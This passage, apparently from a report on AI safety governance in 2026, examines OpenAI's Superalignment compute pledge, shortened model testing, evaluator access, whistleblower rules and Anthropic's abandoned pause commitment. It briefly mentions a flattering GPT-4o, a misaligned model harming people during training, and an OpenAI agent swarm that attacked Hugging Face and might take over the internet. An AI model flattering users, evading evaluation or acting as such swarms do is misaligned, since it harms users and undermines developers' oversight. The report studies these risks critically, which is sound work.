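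Waymo issued several more recalls in 2026. In May it recalled 3,791 cars that might drive into floodwater, and in June 3,871 that might enter closed freeway construction zones, after at least 13 incidents. It had restricted freeway driving before the June recall, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), so it did sometimes limit service before issuing a recall. But in November California banned its cars from freeways after more of them entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and issued a recall over closed freeway lanes before it had a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A second recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

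NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't consider that a careful driver might have been going slower past a school.

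### What chatbot developers do not have

Carmakers and regulators largely agree on what to count, such as injuries or airbag deployments, and can divide the total by miles driven. Developers of chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) have no agreed measure of harm. Even the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies to distressed users often disagreed about which ones were desirable.

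Chatbots also lack a human baseline. Waymo can compare its cars with the people who would otherwise drive the same streets. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot might otherwise turn to a friend, a search engine or nobody, and no public record shows how often each of those leads to harm.

The third difference is that a regulator can order a recall of driverless cars. NHTSA doesn't approve driverless software before launch, but it can demand documents, investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if a company refuses to act. Waymo's recalls were voluntary, but it knew NHTSA had this power when it filed them. No American regulator has a comparable power over chatbots. OpenAI chose to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but if it had refused, users would have had to wait for a lawsuit.

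Even with all three, developers could not use Waymo's method for the most serious dangers. A car company can learn from frequent minor crashes, but nobody can wait for a series of AI-assisted biological attacks to estimate how often they happen. For such risks, developers have to rely much more on argument and indirect evidence, so some researchers want safety cases for training AI models as well.

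## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety: budgets, staff and testing time

Safety research needs the same chips that train and run a company's products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a large share of its chips to one safety problem, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years. The team was meant to protect the public from a danger that OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade and could end in human extinction. OpenAI would have to give up computing power immediately, because chips used by the team could not also run ChatGPT or train the next model.

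### What the pledge said

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to safety work. "Compute" means computing power, and "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of what it acquired later. The pledge was easy to mistake for a larger one. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that the work would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

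Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that its pledge was worth 20 units. If its total then grew fivefold a year, it would reach 2,500 units after two years, and the pledge would be 0.8% of that. OpenAI's real growth rate may have been quite different, but even if the total had only doubled each year, the share would have fallen to 5%.

The schedule was unclear too. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get the 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The table shows how much the schedule matters under the same assumed growth.

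| Reading of the pledge | Share of the total in July 2023 | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.14% |

It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI pledged it to the problem, and although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet", it expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted similar research by those teams towards the pledge, but it could not fairly have included work on the safety of ChatGPT, which it described as additional.

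It was reasonable for OpenAI to promise a fixed amount, since no company knows how many chips it will have in four years, and a fifth of its 2023 computing power was a lot for a single research problem. But OpenAI published neither the total nor a schedule, so nobody outside the company could check whether it was keeping the promise.

### The refusals and the end of the team

The team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 total, according to the half-dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn. Its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary research budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more before the next reassessment could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology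 officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power.

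Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Quartz reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team, reassigned its remaining staff of about 25 and told Wired that other research efforts would absorb the work. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he soon joined Anthropic.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied in a joint statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also quoted. They emphasized rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn read as a shift away from theoretical work on future models.

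There is a decent argument for that shift, because researchers can learn more from a model they can test than from one that doesn't exist yet. But the statement did not say what had happened to the 20%. OpenAI could claim that it had not broken its promise by May 2024, since on the most generous reading most of the computing power was due in the fourth year. To keep the promise after that, it would have had to give the computing power to other teams. Only an account of how much those teams used could show whether it did.

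### From six months of testing to a few days

The time OpenAI allowed for tests became more important if testing was to be the centre of its approach. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week. Testers were given six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless". Some researchers also said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

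Another complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that is still being developed. Such tests can miss whatever later training adds. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released, and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, then head of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder.

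Automation can make some tests much faster. A program can put 100,000 questions to a model overnight, which a team of people could not do in six months. Automation helps much less when the test depends on people, for example when biologists spend weeks finding out whether a model helps them with laboratory work, or when a strange result needs an unplanned follow-up. So the number of days doesn't by itself show that testing got worse. It would help to know which tests OpenAI dropped, and whether any result in those few days could still have delayed a launch.

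A former employee told Obsolete, a publication that covers AI, that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" inside OpenAI, and that this made it hard even for staff to know whether the company was keeping its promises.

The Raine family claims that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market. The report does not settle that claim, because OpenAI had released the model almost a year earlier. The family will need evidence about that launch.

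### Outside evaluators with too little access

By July 2026 independent testers had similar complaints about several companies. Some told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they used to get weeks with a new model but now got days. They often shared a single connection with other testers, and the company capped how much they could use the model.

These limits compound one another. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to give a model 200 tasks and run each one ten times, because results vary. If each run takes two hours and the company allows 20 at once, the 2,000 runs take 200 hours, or a little over eight days. In five days, the evaluator can finish 1,200 runs, or 60%. If another tester uses half the capacity, that drops to 30%. The tasks that matter most for dangerous abilities tend to be long, so these limits affect them most.

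Tests have also become expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to test whether models could find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have avoided that expense but put other people's computers at risk.

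Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators get little time and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who complains too much about having only five days may get no access next time. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that testing just before release is too late, because a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could do harm during training or internal tests. Evaluators who tested a model during training would also need less time at the end, because they would already know it.

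### Why it is hard to count safety staff

Outsiders who can't see a company's computing budget often count its safety staff. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published an estimate that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked full time on safety. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles (Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*).

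The firm counted generously in some ways. It looked for safety work among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and included fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. But it would have missed anyone who does not describe their work online. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their estimates too low, but none of the three offered a better number.

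A narrower definition gives much smaller totals. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which covered technical safety research, estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 30 full-time staff and OpenAI had 15. It left out most of the people who build filters, investigate misuse or secure a company's systems. Olson's estimate could include all of them.

Even a perfect count of safety staff would be a poor measure of how well a company protects people. Imagine two companies with 1,000 employees each. One has a safety department of 50, and nobody else works on safety. The other has no safety department, but every employee spends a tenth of their time on safety, which adds up to 100 full-time jobs. A headcount would put safety staff at 5% in the first company and zero in the second. The people who added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training would probably not have been counted as safety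 staff either, yet their choice affected users' safety.

Spreading safety work across a company is not necessarily better than giving it to a dedicated team. When Anthropic says that safety is "not siloed into one function", outsiders cannot check how much staff time it takes. Shared duties are also easy to neglect under a deadline. Uber's self-driving group, for instance, had no safety division before the Tempe crash.

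Counting publications has similar problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind based on their titles. A title is weak evidence of what a paper contains, and a company can publish a lot of safety research without using it in its products. The most useful figure would probably be the computing power used for safety, with a stated total and a fixed definition. OpenAI's pledge could have made that figure public.

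### The people who left in 2026

Two resignations in February 2026, both reported in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, drew wide attention. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward it for making users more dependent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions".

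By August OpenAI had lost several senior people, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*: Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests; its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that had 159 million views by X's count, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Coxon had worked on training models at both companies and was not a member of a safety team.

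Resignations are weak evidence about a company's conduct. People also leave because of better offers, exhaustion or quarrels, and Axios gave no reasons for the four OpenAI departures. Hitzig and Sharma gave reasons, but Sharma's letter described pressure in general terms, so readers cannot tell which decisions he meant. Hitzig identified a specific commercial plan, so her account is easier to check against what OpenAI does next.

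The threat that researchers will leave may influence a company more than their departure does. A company that depends on a few highly sought-after people has a business reason to listen to them, but a safety leader who leaves can no longer object from inside. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some of its work that August.

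### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned, and shares make up much of many employees' pay. The news site Vox revealed the terms in the same week that the Superalignment team broke up.

Altman said that he had not known of the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" and had never taken back anyone's shares. The threat could still keep former employees quiet, since those who stayed silent would never learn whether the company would have acted on it. OpenAI soon dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Those released could then criticize OpenAI without that penalty, but ordinary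 confidentiality agreements still applied and could stop them from revealing test results that would prove their claims.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees with ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, known as "Right to Warn", which asked companies to go further. According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, it called on them to:

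- stop using agreements that bar staff from speaking about risks;
- support an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators;
- allow open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who raise concerns.

The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangers from AI involve no illegal act. The letter was not binding, and its signatories were asking the companies they wanted to criticise to protect them.

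Some companies have since put part of this in writing. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation, and Anthropic has made similar promises in its safety framework. Employees and outsiders can hold a company to a policy it has published. But the company still investigates complaints about itself, and the public doesn't hear about those it handles well in private, so outsiders can't tell from a lack of news whether staff use these channels.

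### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers, even when no other law has been broken. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

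The law's protections have wide gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably many of the engineers who train the models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, so an employee who warned that a chatbot was encouraging a suicidal teenager would have to rely on other laws. The list of people to whom an employee can safely report excludes journalists and independent safety organisations.

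It is too early to say how much the law has been used. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports, which should give the first real count.

A lawsuit against xAI is an example of what an employee has to argue without the new law. Devin Kim, an early engineer at the company, sued in June 2026, claiming it had fired him the previous September for raising safety concerns about Grok. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, he says he was fired just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Kim blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, and says Musk had wanted proper testing. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* quotes the claim in his complaint that Ba "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one".

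These are one side's allegations, and xAI had not commented when the reports appeared. Because Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, he will probably have to rely on California's older law, which protects people who report suspected illegal acts. That may be why he claims in his complaint that the lack of safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

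Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that this meant sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation. The three replied in an open letter that they had followed the company's working norms and had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (its top executives). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they worried their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

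OpenAI replied that the firings were "not about raising safety concerns". It said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wrote that the reasons the researchers said they were given looked like a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. He also noted that the Journal later reported that the firings had resulted from a leak investigation.

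A company needs to keep some secrets, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. If the researchers passed on such material without permission, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. The dismissals look much worse if executives had approved the contact, as the researchers say. The public has seen neither the investigation's findings nor the messages that would show what the executives knew.

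SB 53 may not help the three even if their account is right, because an outside safety organisation is not among the recipients the law names for reports. Whichever side is right, their colleagues also have a practical problem, because OpenAI encourages its researchers to work with outside safety groups but has not explained publicly what these three did that it considers to have gone too far.

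## Anthropic's promise to pause: made in 2023, dropped in February 2026, and the delay of November 2026

In 2023, two months after OpenAI promised computing power for safety, Anthropic promised to halt training or hold back a release if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and to wait until its safeguards were adequate. The promise was meant to protect the public from catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks, but by keeping it, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 but still delayed its next model that November.

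### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

The promise to pause was part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each "AI Safety Level" (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of an ability to copy itself without human help. Anthropic would then need much stronger security against theft, and could not release the model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe.

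Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet these requirements. It expected the requirements to become a real constraint within a year or two. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated it at the start. Under an exception in the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones.

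Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | If it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong case for safety, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
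| Rivals' dangerous models | They do not make Anthropic's own acceptable | Anthropic may take them into account, but its board and an oversight trust must approve if they play a major role |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific lists, written before the models reach each level | Goals for Anthropic, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| Evidence for the public | Reports on individual models | Risk reports every three to six months, public goals, and outside review in some cases |

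Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. The company gave up its promise about later models, including the commitment to stop if it could not protect them from highly capable state hackers. Anthropic now recommends that level of security to the industry but does not promise to reach it alone.

Anthropic's leaders could make this change without the agreement of anyone outside the company. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. This requirement lets the trust give its views but not block a change.

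### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leads to a bad result for everyone. Its argument has four steps:

1. If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would carry on.
2. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
3. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
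4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

A game with invented numbers helps separate what a company loses by pausing from what its pause does for everyone else. Companies A and B can each pause or race. A company earns 10 points if it is ahead, 5 if the two are level, and 0 if it is behind. Each company loses 50 points if there is a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pause, 10% if only one races, and 14% if both race.

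| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 (risk 2%) | A gets −5, B gets 5 (risk 10%) |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets −5 (risk 10%) | A gets −2, B gets −2 (risk 14%) |

If both pause, for example, each gets 5 − (2% × 50) = 4. A does better by racing whether B pauses (5 instead of 4) or races (−2 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both race and get −2, although each would get 4 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

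In this example, pausing alone is bad for A but makes the public safer, since the risk falls from 14% to 10%. Anthropic's fourth step holds only if the risk rises when A pauses. For that to happen, A's presence at the frontier would have to reduce the risk from B's models by more than A's own models add. So the argument depends on the evidence for the first three steps.

There is good evidence that rivals would carry on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Anthropic believes that companies copy each other's good behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those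 companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a pause might also have some influence, though a rival would lose far more by copying a pause than by copying most safety practices. Anthropic never found out whether rivals would follow, and it acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The second step assumes that Anthropic is considerably more careful than the others. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8%. So if all five are equally careful, a pause by any of them lowers the risk. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic also had incidents like the Hugging Face breach, though less severe. A later section compares the companies' safety frameworks.

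The third step is more persuasive, because researchers can't study a model they don't have. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. However, a company that pauses keeps its existing models. In 2023, Anthropic planned to use the strongest models from one safety level to develop safeguards for the next. Amodei also accepts, in a footnote to his November essay, that Anthropic's example would still have some effect if the company were not in the lead. A three-month pause would therefore damage its research and influence much less than a three-year one.

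Even if all four steps are right, they justify making an exception to the promise, not dropping it. Anthropic could have kept pausing as the default and allowed itself to continue if a reckless rival was about to overtake it. The 2024 version already came close to this. Under version 3.0, Anthropic continues by default and has to stop only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, which it will often lack. Anthropic also found specific lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, which is a good reason to rewrite the lists but doesn't explain why missing a safety requirement should no longer stop development.

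### What the broken promise cost in trust

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely believed Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much.

Part of the dispute is about how firm the promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, admits that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in just those terms more than a dozen times, and had told him to hold the company to it.

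The text of the 2023 policy supports the critic. Anthropic did reserve the right to revise the policy, and called it an early iteration. But a company that can drop a commitment when it becomes expensive has only told the public what it currently intends to do. Anthropic did at least announce the change and explain why it made it, unlike OpenAI with its computing pledge.

### Racing to the Precipice

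Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more general version of the dilemma in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has an ability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The safety level is also the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

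A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if the winner's AI causes one. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*.

1. If the leader wins with safety level *s*, the other team gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
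2. To overtake, the other team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then get almost *s* − *d*.
3. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than *d*/*e*.
4. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

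Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The most surprising result is that the danger can also rise when teams know how capable they all are. Suppose two complete enemies have abilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both abilities are public, the average lead is one third, so the average safety level is also one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. Teams give up more safety when they know the race is close. This is a reason to be careful about publishing how capable a model is, but not about publishing how well a company protects people from it.

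The model also gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's argument. If a team close behind the leader drops back, the lead grows and the leader can take fewer risks, so a pause by the second-placed company might reduce the danger. But the leader in the model uses its whole advantage for safety, whereas a real company might use it to sell more or move further ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman left out much else that matters in practice. The race in their model has one winner and one possible disaster at the end, while real developers release many models and can cause harm along the way. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't break a promise or respond to a rival's pause. Safety always slows a team down in the model, although real customers may prefer a safer product. The model also has no government to punish a team that takes too much risk.

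### From an open letter to a six-week delay

In a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked governments to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the letter in *How to pace the US frontier* and takes pacing to mean controlling when developers can build AI above a specified level of ability. Unlike a complete pause, pacing allows progress to continue.

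Amodei adopted the phrase in his essay of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that July, which a later section describes, had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

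His plan had three parts: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, who check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture by the end of November, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

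Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei published his second essay and announced several measures:

- Anthropic would start pretraining its next model (the first and longest stage of training) in January instead of November, and later still if it was not satisfied with its safety progress.
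- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research was exempt.
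- It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, including some senior technical leaders. Dozens had already moved.

The delay in training and the hold on releases concern different models and different risks, though some news reports merged them. The training delay was meant to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned with human values. The company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its systems, as Mathur reported, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The hold on releases dealt with misuse by customers.

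Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. He still considered a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment is much looser than the 2023 one, which tied a pause to defined abilities and safeguards. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how the company would discover that it was wrong.

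### How much six weeks is worth

Suppose a model's capability, measured by the length of task it can complete, doubles every four months, or about 122 days. Over a six-week (42-day) delay, it would grow by a factor of 2^(42/122), or about 1.27. If Anthropic and a rival could both build a model for ten-hour tasks when the delay began, the rival could build one for tasks of nearly 13 hours by the time Anthropic resumed.

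| Delay | Growth in capability over that time |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with research) | 1.08 |
| Six weeks (the delay in pretraining) | 1.27 |
| 60 days (the shortest wait Amodei wants by law) | 1.41 |
| 90 days (the longest, unless an agency extends it) | 1.67 |

These figures probably overstate what Anthropic gave up, because it could keep improving its existing models while pretraining was on hold. The table also overstates the loss from the 14-day wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new model's advantage over it. Still, if American developers are about three months apart, a six-week delay could erase half of a developer's lead.

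How much the delay mattered also depends on how fast Anthropic was moving. In its study published on 5 November, METR estimated that scores for the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure is much less reliable than the test scores. If capability doubled every two months instead of four, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in six weeks. Anthropic would then give up more progress by delaying, while its safety researchers would still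 gain only six weeks.

METR's finding also raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own policy. In version 3.0 of the policy, the company calls a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold.

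The comparison is not exact. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.5 times the earlier one, not 1.9 times. But METR used a more recent baseline than the policy does, so if progress was slower before 2024, the increase over the policy's baseline would be larger. Sam McCandlish, the officer in charge of the policy, promised that Anthropic would provide its own analysis of where it stood (ETV Bharat).

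Crossing the line would probably not have obliged Anthropic to pause under version 3.0. One condition requires "clear evidence" that no rival would soon have a similar model, which would be hard to find because the leading companies are so close together. The other requires strong evidence that every relevant rival can make a good case for its safety. The delay was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

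### Too little to trust, or too much regulation

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the delay cannot be verified. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Anthropic had also kept releasing its main products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

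The blogger also points out that investors already knew about the delay. Anthropic had reportedly disclosed in its October prospectus that it had recently decided to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. This makes it more likely that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but the rise is a poor guide to what the delay cost. Investors could already have taken the delay into account, and the company joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

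The listing gives Anthropic's leaders another reason to keep future delays short. The company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later fell to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Shareholders who paid those prices will expect rapid growth. But the timing alone doesn't show that Amodei announced the delay to please them.

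Embedded evaluators could answer the complaint about verification if Anthropic let them confirm when training was due to start, when it did start and what changed in between. Mowshowitz thinks their access already falls short of the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. McCandlish says METR's study of Anthropic's pace began well before this commitment and was separate from it (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). The study's heavy redactions show how much Anthropic may want to withhold, but not how the new arrangement will work.

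Other critics fear that Anthropic wants too much regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had thought about how to control AI but not about how to control the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expected rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" to favour those companies.

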